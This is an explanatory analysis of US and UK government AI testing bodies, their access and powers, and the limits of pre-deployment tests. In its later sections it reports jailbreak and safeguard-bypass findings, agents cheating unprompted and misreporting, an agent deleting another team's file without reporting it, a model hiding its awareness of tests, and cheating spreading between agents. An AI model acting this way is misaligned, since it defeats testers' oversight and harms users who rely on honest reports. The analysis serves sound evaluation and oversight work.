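The center used to publish reports on the models it tested. A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told the center to pause these reports while agencies put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the Journal's article. The center would keep testing models and sharing the results within the government. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work the center was already doing. A White House spokeswoman replied that carrying out the president's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort."

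In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press wrote that the center no longer published its research. The halt does not seem to have been total, because in late November the center's page still listed an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model released on June 16, a week after news of the pause. If officials allow reports on Chinese models but not American ones, readers will get a skewed view of where the dangers are.

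Officials had a legitimate concern behind the pause: people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and a detailed report might show them how. The center could address this by publishing its conclusions without the dangerous details. The stated reason for the pause is also weaker now, since the White House says it completed the framework in August.

When the center does not publish its test results, the developer describes them instead, as Anthropic did after the tests of Fable 5's safeguards. Readers then have no government document to compare with the company's account.

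Three federal offices or groups now help decide what happens to a frontier model, but none openly holds all the powers a regulator would need.

| Who | Can it test? | Can it publish? | Can it forbid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Yes, if the developer agrees | Largely on hold since June 2026 | No |
| NSA and its partners under the June order | Yes, for cyber capabilities, if the developer agrees | The benchmark is secret; agencies share results with developers as they see fit | No |
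| Commerce's export-control bureau | Relies on other agencies' analysis | Can act by private letter | Yes, on disputed legal grounds |

The Associated Press draws a comparison with the car industry, where the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, shares the data with the public and sets national safety standards. CAISI also runs tests, but so far it shares little data with the public, and its standards are voluntary.

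### Reporting to the White House

The same November report raised doubts about the center's independence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked people at the center to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff, so it is hard to judge how much has changed in practice. Critics fear political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and possibly more money.

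The optimists are right to raise the center's influence, because the June order largely left the center out, but the critics' worry seems more serious. Kessler told Congress that the export-control bureau relies on the center to analyze risks, so the center's findings can contribute to an order taking a product off the market. If officials could quietly soften findings to help one company, they could also make them harsher to hurt another. An informal arrangement makes such changes harder to detect, because Congress would have no written rule to check them against.

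The White House did not answer the news agency's questions about the center. It replied that Trump had formally established the Super Intelligence Force and ordered his council of science advisers to report on risks, and that he would ensure continued American leadership. The Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (October 2026) describes the Force as a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Critics quoted in TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* said the new body "isn't the answer."

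It isn't clear whether the Force will direct the center, use its results or compete with it. There is work for both. In September Trump asked the leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and by November the administration had not explained who would check that the companies were policing themselves. The center already has agreements with most of them and experience testing their models. An intelligence chief has better access to secret information about threats, but is likely to publish less.

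### The bill to put the center into law

On June 25 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish the center in law. A later administration could then not abolish it without Congress. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 through 2032 and rename the center again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

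Obernolte himself called the sum insufficient. He proposed raising it to $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much the center needed. He also proposed lifting the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire, then withdrew that proposal too. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill. The $20 million is only an authorization, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

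The bill would make the center harder to close, but Roll Call mentions no new power to demand a model or hold up a release. Other members of the House proposed stronger measures in July, after the Hugging Face break-in. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) describes one bill that would let federal authorities halt AI models and another that would require developers to submit the most powerful models to independent security auditors accredited by the Commerce Department.

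## What can the UK's AI Security Institute do?

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) does much the same work as the American center with about eight times the money, and it still publishes many of its results. But it has no legal power over developers either, and most of the companies whose models it wants to test are foreign. This became a serious problem in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop sending AISI new models.

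### Staff, budget and place in government

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, founded the institute in November 2023, the month he hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 14, 2025. Despite the change, its staff still study subjects such as how chatbots persuade people, alongside cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and agents that evade human control.

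The institute had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024. By October 2026 it had more than a hundred technical experts, according to Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. Its budget is roughly $80 million a year, judging by the Associated Press's comparison with the American center.

AISI is part of the government, not an independent agency. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) describes it as a directorate of the science department, though by autumn 2026 the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, was answering press questions about it. In December 2025, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser. These ties help its findings reach the people in charge, but they also let ministers change its priorities.

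### How voluntary testing works

Developers choose whether to offer AISI a model. Narayan told Parliament on July 8 that AISI had early access to the recent core models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Microsoft agreed in May to work with AISI on testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards.

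The most detailed public description of the process is the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024. It describes three tiers of testing, then still a pilot:

1. Automated tests look for signs of trouble in many areas. They take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checks and a report.
2. If a model seems much more capable than earlier ones in a dangerous area, staff spend one to two weeks on manual work, such as inventing new attacks.
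3. If the jump is large or the results are alarming, outside specialists may attack the model at length, or researchers may measure how much it helps people compared with a web search. This can take several weeks.

Testing a model that required all three tiers could easily take more than a month. OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 lasted about two weeks, which would have been long enough for the first tier and perhaps the second.

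Testers' access varies. Anthropic gave AISI an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and the institute ran its July 2026 tests, which went wrong, with the developers' cyber filters switched off. Some companies have also let AISI attack the monitoring systems they use internally. This is one of the few ways a government body already examines what happens before release, though here too it can do so only when companies invite it.

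AISI then gives the developer feedback, such as attacks that worked or areas where the model helped with openly harmful requests, and the developer decides what to do about it. AISI also publishes some results, but sometimes only after customers can already use the model. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week it was released in early September. On September 28, more than three weeks after the release, AISI reported that, in simulations, Astra carried out unauthorized attacks on software projects more often than earlier OpenAI models.

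In its 2024 account, the institute wrote that the science was too young for outside tests to certify a system as safe. This is a difficulty for any proposal that AISI approve models before release. A pre-release check could still work without certifying safety, for example by blocking models in which testers had found a specific serious danger.

### What the tests have found

In December 2025 AISI published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of tests on more than 30 models. The testers got around the safeguards of every system they tried. But according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold increase.

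A rule against releasing any model with a known bypass would therefore have blocked every model in the report. A regulator could instead require safeguards that withstand skilled testers for some minimum time, but that time can fall suddenly when someone invents a better attack. In February 2026 AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems.

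The report also tracked dangerous abilities. Models completed under 9% of apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks in 2023 and around 50% in 2025. A model also completed an expert-level task for the first time in 2025. In biology and chemistry, models outperformed PhD-level researchers on knowledge tests and helped novices succeed at laboratory work they previously could not have done. The government stressed that these controlled tests did not assess real-world risk. Anyone deciding whether to release a model would still have to judge how much danger a given score represents.

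Some of these findings were soon out of date. The report estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete alone was doubling roughly every eight months, but by May 2026 AISI put the doubling time at a few months. In December AISI reported that its most difficult hacking challenge had taken a pair of OpenAI tools five hours to beat (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). The 2025 tests had also found no harmful spontaneous behavior, but seven months later Mythos 5 attacked a real software project.

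AISI has two newer results on open-weight models. In July 2026 it found that leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025, so defenders have less time to prepare before anyone can download a model with a dangerous ability. In October AISI tested removing hazardous material from the training data, a defense that Tse and colleagues rate among the most durable. It found that this was effective for open models that work with proteins, but that further training by a user might undo it.

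### What developers changed

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. The UK government's factsheet on the trends report, *AI Security Institute* (2025), says developers use the findings to strengthen their safeguards, but it doesn't name a company or a specific fix.

The companies have been more specific. In September 2025 OpenAI said that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, and that some had led to fixes. Anthropic said that British and American government testers had found a universal jailbreak so serious that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of fixing only that flaw. Both companies benefit from looking responsive, but they have no apparent reason to invent flaws in their own products.

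AISI has less influence when a finding might delay a launch. Anthropic released Fable 5 even though AISI had made progress toward a universal jailbreak. The company added a new filter only after the US Commerce Department forced the model offline over a finding by Amazon.

### Losing access in September 2026

The US government's June export controls cut AISI off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 partway through an evaluation. The next interruption targeted the institute directly.

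In the first week of September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 only to selected American organizations. Jones reports that this was the first time the company had released a model without submitting it to AISI. On September 22, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) cites reports that AISI would not get these models either.

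Two days later, Politico reported the reason. The Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the story (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). An administration official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model." But AISI had tested Fable 5 before its launch in June and Astra around its release in early September, so the administration official's claim can be true only if American testers had gone first both times.

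On October 12, the Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported, citing the Telegraph, that the administration had reversed itself. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which matches the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories. The gap for Mythos 5.1 was at least five weeks. Also on October 12, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models. Opus 5.5 had been on sale for almost three weeks by then, so testing it could lead to fixes but could no longer affect the decision to release it.

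### Should testing be a legal duty?

Before winning the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. Britain still has no such law. Narayan defended the voluntary system in evidence to Parliament on July 8, before the incident in AISI's own tests, but said legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach. In early August, after the incident, the government had still not committed to replacing that system, eWEEK reported.

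In his October speech, Narayan went further and promised to "legislate wherever necessary." He compared the present with the Industrial Revolution, when Parliament passed laws to protect child workers but achieved little until it created a factory inspectorate in 1833, with four inspectors. Narayan used the story to argue that expertise matters as much as law. It can also be used to argue against the present system, because AISI, unlike the factory inspectors, has no laws to enforce.

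A week later the government sought some powers through its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a modest amendment, tabled on October 19, to help officials learn how AI security incidents happen. Elle Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes a much broader power. If an energy company used an AI model, the government could treat the developer as a critical supplier, wherever it was based. Officials could then inspect the developer, test its systems or require it to test its models, with penalties for refusing. The power would depend on who used a model, so it would be a poor way to examine one that had no British customers yet. Ministers also planned to consult industry and write further regulations first.

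In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, asked for more. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of any legal power to get access to models, control their internal use or stop their deployment. The MPs praised AISI but pointed out that voluntary cooperation doesn't settle what happens when AISI and a company assess a model differently.

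The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law on AI testing on December 6. He told the BBC that such a law might lose Britain access to frontier models, and that no country could pass one alone. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying that dealing with AI risks is "not as easy" as passing a law. Officials also feared that creating a regulator could lose AISI its early access to American models. Days earlier, the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, had called for testing before release to become the norm. Liam Byrne, who chairs the MPs' committee, replied that Parliament could still set terms for AI sold in Britain.

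Reynolds's worry is reasonable, but some evidence suggests he overstates it. Elle Smith, who opposes the cyber bill's new powers, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with their US releases, developers delayed or withheld 7% of releases in the UK and 11% in the European Union, which has a much stricter AI law. The difference is only four percentage points, although losing one leading model could matter more than losing several minor ones. AISI also lost access in September without any British law provoking the loss, so staying voluntary is not a reliable way to keep access.

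Byrne's condition on sales in Britain would give the government leverage over Anthropic for Opus 5.5, because Anthropic wants British customers, but it would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organizations. Even if a model is on sale in Britain, British law could require its developer to share it when the United States has asked the developer not to. An agreement with the US government would probably do more to get AISI early access than a British statute would, though a statute could still require companies to report incidents or withdraw a dangerous service from the British market.

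### AISI and its American counterpart

| | AISI | American center |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | Roughly $80 million, going by the Associated Press's comparison | Up to $10 million in fiscal 2026 |
| Staff | More than 100 technical experts | Small, with recent departures |
| Publication | Regular, with critical findings about named American models | Largely on hold since June 2026 |
| Independence | Part of government, under ministers | Part of the Commerce Department, with reported informal links to the White House |
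| Access to closed models | Needs the developer's consent, and in practice Washington's | Needs the developer's consent |
| Who could act on its findings | No British body with power to stop a frontier release | Commerce's export-control bureau, on disputed legal grounds |

AISI is stronger on capacity and openness. Its testing software, Inspect, is free, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that evaluators in the United States and several other national institutes use it. This gives Britain some influence over how other countries test models, even when it can't get access to a particular model.

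The two bodies also work together. They published joint tests of one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model in late 2024. In July 2026, weeks after US officials had paused the American center's reports, the two bodies published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber tasks.

Neither body has much formal independence. The White House doesn't have the direct influence over AISI's staff that it has over American staff, but the British government wants AI investment and good relations with Washington, so ministers may not welcome a damaging report on an American company. AISI also needs the goodwill of the companies it criticizes. The Astra report suggests that these pressures haven't silenced it, though outsiders can't know what it has chosen not to publish.

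The American center has more leverage over OpenAI and Anthropic because they are American companies, and after June they knew that the same department could take their products off the market. AISI can offer developers free expert testing and a respected name, which gives them good reason to cooperate unless a more powerful government objects. Chinese developers are largely beyond the reach of both bodies before they release a model. AISI can download and test a model without permission once its developer has published the weights, but nobody can recall the weights at that point.

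## What can a pre-deployment test show about a model?

Even if AISI or its American counterpart had guaranteed access to every frontier model and the power to hold one back, it would still have to base each decision on test results. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warned in July 2026 that there was still no settled science of assessing these models. Two of its three authors had held senior AI posts at the NSA and NIST.

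Tests are much better at finding a danger than at ruling one out. If a model breaks into a test network, testers know it can, but if it fails, it may have lacked time, the right tools or clear instructions. Testers mainly examine which dangerous tasks a model can do, how well its safeguards hold, how it behaves when it works alone, and how much it helps a person. In each case, a pass means that the testers didn't find the danger they were looking for.

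### Dangerous capabilities

In a capability test, a model attempts tasks that stand in for harmful ones. Cybersecurity testers often hide a string of characters, called a "flag," on a computer that the model must break into. For other subjects, the AI Security Institute has asked models sets of questions and had another model grade the answers using experts' marking schemes, after checking the grading model's marks against human ones.

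AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on December 1, describes a much harder test. The models had to break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose designers had reviewed its security and had not intentionally left a way in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time.

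GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts on this network, which implies with 95% confidence that its true success rate there is at least 78%. The test shows that the model can succeed, but not whether a customer could get it to, because AISI had switched off the cyber safeguards. Sol's failures are weaker evidence that it can't. If it also had 12 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 22%, and a criminal could keep trying until one attempt worked.

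### Why a capability score is a lower bound

Models read and write text in tokens, which are usually a little shorter than a word. Testers limit how many tokens an agent can use on a task, partly because tokens cost money. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* showed how much this limit affects test results.

AISI measured how models' scores changed as it varied their token budgets from small to very large. About 8% of its hacking tasks required a budget of at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some required 50 million. With a limit below 10 million tokens, testers would have recorded that the models couldn't do any of these tasks.

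The token limit matters most for long tasks, which are the most likely to exceed it. In hacking and programming, AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a minute's work to millions for an hour's and billions for a week's. A serious attack can be very long. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, one of its simulated attacks, and no model finished it with a budget of fewer than 30 million tokens.

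The token budget that testers give a model could change a regulator's decision. AISI estimates the longest hacking task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. For frontier models, the estimate was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. If a law required extra safeguards for any model that could manage an eight-hour attack, whether a model needed them could depend on the budget the testers chose. Newer models also gained more from a larger budget than older ones did, so a test with a fixed budget may underestimate each generation's abilities by more than the last.

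*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, an AISI technical paper (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), used deliberately simple methods. It gave agents more tokens, summarized their earlier work so they could keep going, and let them submit answers repeatedly. A determined attacker could probably do better. In some runs, the agents also learned whether each answer was right. Hackers often get this feedback anyway, because an exploit either works or doesn't, but someone designing a biological virus would need a laboratory to get it.

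Spending more on a test doesn't always raise a model's score. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. METR (2026) suggests that testers can rely on the raw score if it barely changes with spending, but must take spending into account if the score keeps rising. A score that has stopped rising is some of the best evidence that a model lacks an ability, although McFadyen and colleagues warn that a time limit or a poor setup can produce the same pattern. Testers also have to decide whose budget to imitate. An intelligence service can spend far more than a lone criminal, but the criminal may be able to afford what is expensive today once tokens get cheaper.

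A model's test score is a lower bound on its ability only if the model did not cheat. When NIST reviewed attempts at Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks, it identified three instances in which OpenAI's GPT-5 had found a solution online. AISI's staff read the records of agents' work to catch this before publishing results, but the records are long. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026) reports that Meta's researchers built a test called HackBench from 169 records of this kind, most with cheating that the researchers had inserted. A typical record ran to more than a million characters and contained a single command that amounted to cheating. Claude Opus 5, the best model at finding these commands, scored about 65 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missed cheating and false alarms.

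### Safeguards

Safeguard tests measure how hard it is to get a model to give help that it should refuse. One successful attack proves that the safeguards can be bypassed, but failed attacks prove little unless the testers report how hard they tried. The most useful results therefore include the time or money spent on the attacks.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety research group FAR.AI, describes identical tests on four leading models to measure how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The testers got past the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but not those of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. This demonstrates that $300 is enough to break the first two models, but it is less certain that the other two are secure, because a better attacker might still succeed. Amazon's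 researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards the month before.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For attempts to get help with chemical weapons, the chance was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt had an independent 1.4% chance, an attacker who made 50 attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

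Real attempts aren't independent, because some attackers are much better than others. In Gray Swan's public contest that November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded in 2.8% of them. They averaged more than 1,200 attempts each, yet only about a quarter of the contestants ever succeeded. Some people may have made only a few attempts, but skill probably explains much of the difference. A regulator worried about capable attackers would learn more from how quickly the best contestants succeeded than from the overall success rate.

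When a model fails a test, the developer can usually fix the specific weakness that testers report. A pass supports only the conclusion that attackers with the testers' skill and budget would probably have trouble for now.

### Agents working alone

Behavioral tests examine what an agent does when left to finish a job alone. Gray Swan's test gives agents ordinary tasks and counts how often they cheat. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

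A failure like this is informative because nobody asked the agent to misbehave. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked tried to cheat on some hacking tests, also without being prompted to. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, over 475 runs each. The true rates may be higher, since AISI's monitoring software could have missed some attempts. Asking the models was not a reliable check, because they did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

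Passing a pre-deployment test shows only how a model behaves in situations the testers thought of. AISI, for example, had not foreseen the deception in the Mythos 5 incident. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and 25 of them involved both exceeding the task and some form of deception. Testers can turn such cases into new tests, but only after they have occurred.

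### Trials with human users

A model may score well on biology questions and still be little help to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. An uplift trial measures that help directly. Researchers give some volunteers a model and others only existing tools such as web search, then compare how well the two groups complete a task. This resembles the incremental-risk test that Hoefer described.

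The result depends heavily on who takes part. If the concern is misuse by amateurs, the volunteers should be amateurs. The AI Security Institute also considers how long the volunteers have, whether they have a reason to do well and whether anyone checks that they are paying attention. Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they choose a harmless task that requires similar skills. If that task is a good substitute and people with the model do much better than people without it, this is probably the most direct evidence of misuse risk a test can provide.

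A trial that finds no clear benefit is harder to interpret because most trials are small. Suppose 50 people use web search and five succeed, while another 50 use a model and ten succeed. The success rate has doubled from 10% to 20%, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 4 percentage points worse to 24 points better. A careless reader could report that the model made no significant difference. The researchers would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real increase of that size.

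Few regulators could run a trial that size for every model within a few weeks. AISI uses human trials partly to learn what level of ability should cause concern, and then tracks that ability in later models with cheaper automated tests. This saves time, but it works only if the automated scores still reflect how much the model helps people.

### Averages and worst cases

Many benchmarks report a model's average score, which can hide how badly it does at its worst. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap between average and worst performance with 544 questions that are easy for most people, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four similar versions, and each of 18 models answered every question six times.

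The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would get all four versions right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this stricter measure. Gaps between models also widened. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points on the stricter measure.

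GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries. If its errors had been random, it would have got 16 answers in a row right only about 70% of the time (0.978^16 ≈ 0.70). It did so 92.4% of the time, because most of its errors fell on a few questions that it got wrong almost every time. This pattern is good for users who never ask those questions, but in a safeguard it would help an attacker, who could find one dependable weakness and use it repeatedly.

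Users should expect lower error rates than these in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had answered incorrectly. People working without tools also made mistakes, answering 90.8% of the original questions in the final set correctly. The test also measures reliability on simple tasks, not danger. But anyone who relies on a safety filter to work every time should want to know its worst results as well as its average.

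### No failures in 3,000 trials

Suppose testers try 3,000 times to make a model fail and never succeed. Let *p* be the true chance of failure on each trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate that the test can't rule out at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*(1 − p)^n = 0.05*, so *p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*, or roughly *3/n*

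With 3,000 trials, *p* is about 0.1%. If people use a model 10 million times a day, that rate would allow 10,000 failures a day.

| Trials with no failure | Highest failure rate still possible | Failures a day in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the test can't show this. Ten thousand failures would be a nuisance if the model were miscounting coffee mugs, but could be a catastrophe if it were giving useful answers about making a virus. A regulator would have to decide how much risk to accept.

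Even these limits assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Running 30 questions 100 times each also makes 3,000 trials, but they mostly show how a model does on those 30 questions. In one group of four spatial puzzles, Kelly and colleagues found that 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, which had 78 wrong answers in 108 tries. The other three versions had only 11 wrong answers in total. Testers who had written only those three would have thought the models had almost no trouble with that kind of puzzle.

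A failure rate measured in testing is less reliable for deliberate misuse than for ordinary use, because attackers search for requests that get past the safeguards. A filter might stop all 3,000 of a tester's requests and still let through nearly every request worded in a way the tester didn't try. For deliberate misuse, an estimate of the effort an attack would take is a better guide than a failure rate.

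### Comparing models

Tests can rank models even when their exact failure rate in real use is unknown. Gray Swan ran 20 models through the same 25 scenarios, repeating each variant five times. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A gap that wide is very unlikely to be due to chance. These rates don't show how often an agent would cheat in a particular office, but a company choosing between the two models for similar work has good reason to prefer Astra.

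Small differences between models are much less useful. GPT-6.2 Sol's rate of 1.1% is hardly different from Astra's. In AISI's cheating tests, the difference between 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 11.4% for GPT-5.5 could easily be due to chance, even with 475 runs of each model.

A ranking can also change with the test. Forkast reports that METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had evaluated before, but in AISI's tests Sol cheated slightly less than the older GPT-5.4. Gemini 4 Neon came third in Kelly and colleagues' reliability test, ahead of every Anthropic model, but Faisal reports that the seven models with the lowest cheating rates in Gray Swan's test all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

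Rankings could help a regulator decide which models to examine more closely. They are a poor basis for approving a model, because the safest of 20 models may still be too dangerous to release.

### Models that recognize tests

A test is less informative if the model detects that it is being tested. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) put an open-source agent called OpenClaw inside a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software, and tried to hide from the agent where it was running. AISI reported that the agent still identified the institute by name, identified one of its human operators and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research history.

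Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined GPT-5.6 Sol for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. Forkast reports that Sol tried to work out what the testers were measuring but was completely wrong in about 70% of the samples in question. This is only partly reassuring, because the next version may guess better. Forkast also says that Sol had learned not to reveal its awareness of tests, which would make attempts to play to the test harder to detect from its written reasoning.

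A model that recognizes it is being tested can distort the results in either direction. If it behaves well for the testers, it will look safer than it is, and if it hides an ability, it will look less capable. But it may also behave worse because it thinks nothing around it is real, as Mythos 5 did when it often reasoned that its targets were simulated.

Running more tests doesn't fix this. Suppose a model recognizes 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in them, but misbehaves in 1% of the situations it takes to be real. Testers will observe misbehavior in 0.2% of trials, a fifth of the rate in real use. More trials would make that estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 1%. Testers would do better to make their tests more realistic or compare the results with records of the model's real work. However, few such records exist before release, and they belong to the developer.

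### Updates, new tools and new attacks

Test results depend partly on how much a model reasons before it answers, an adjustable setting. Kelly and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 met their strict standard in 67.6% of question groups with the most reasoning but 35.3% with little. The weights were the same in both cases, so a developer that turned down the setting to save money could make a tested model much less reliable without retraining it.

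Developers also replace models. Kelly and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to help select questions for their test. Before the main evaluation, Google withdrew that model and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A business that had approved the older model could have ended up using the newer one.

The AI Security Institute suggests testing again when a developer makes a major update, connects a model to web search or other software, or lets customers train it further. Outsiders can also change what a model can do by building better software for running agents. Safeguards may weaken without any change by the developer if someone discovers a new attack. Repeating every test after each small change would be slow, so a regulator would need to decide which changes count as major. Quick automated tests, like those in the first of the institute's three tiers, could cover the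 smaller changes.

### Does safety depend on how people use a model?

Some critics object to testing models for safety at all, because the same ability can be safe or dangerous depending on who uses it and how. A security engineer and a criminal may both ask a model to find flaws in a program and get the same answer. If so, testing the model alone can't show whether it is safe to release.

There is good evidence that a model can behave differently among other agents than it does alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the teammate's cheating had succeeded, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared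 with 2% of the others. Testing one agent at a time would have missed most of this cheating. Large groups of agents have also acted together outside experiments, as when about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

Internal use raises a similar problem. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, point out that outside testers have mostly worked through an API, which lets software send requests to a model. Testers with only this access can't see what permissions a company gives its own agents or whether anyone reads the alarms from its monitoring system, so an audit has to check those.

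These are strong arguments against treating any test as a general certificate of safety, but weaker ones against testing before release. Context affects how much harm an ability can do, but a model that can't find software flaws won't find them for a criminal either. Testers can also reproduce some of the context by testing agents in teams and giving them the tools that customers will have. Regulators can test for malicious use too, since they know that a model open to the public will have some malicious users.

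The objection does support narrower approvals. A regulator could approve a particular version with particular tools for particular customers, much as Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners for security work. Such an approval wouldn't be possible for an open-weight model, because the developer can't control who uses the model or what they connect it to. Testers would have to rely on the worst-case testing that Tse and colleagues recommend.

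### Questions that tests can and can't answer

| Question | How much a test can establish | Main condition or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Can this version carry out a particular dangerous task? | Settles it if the model succeeds | Testers must rule out cheating |
| Does a known attack get past this version's safeguards? | Settles it | A developer may fix the weakness later |
| Does one model cheat much more than another in the same scenarios? | Settles it if the gap is large | The order may differ in other scenarios |
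| Does the model lack a dangerous ability? | Informs the answer | Failure is stronger evidence if more spending no longer raises the score |
| What would an attacker have to spend? | Informs the answer | A better attacker may need less than the testers did |
| Would the model help an amateur make a weapon? | Informs the answer | Volunteers work on a harmless substitute |
| How often will the model fail in real use? | Informs the answer | Trials must resemble real use, and the model must not behave differently in tests |
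| What will the model do after a major update or with a new tool? | Can't reach it | Testers have to test the new version |
| Does the company supervise its own agents properly? | Can't reach it | An auditor needs access to the company's systems and staff |
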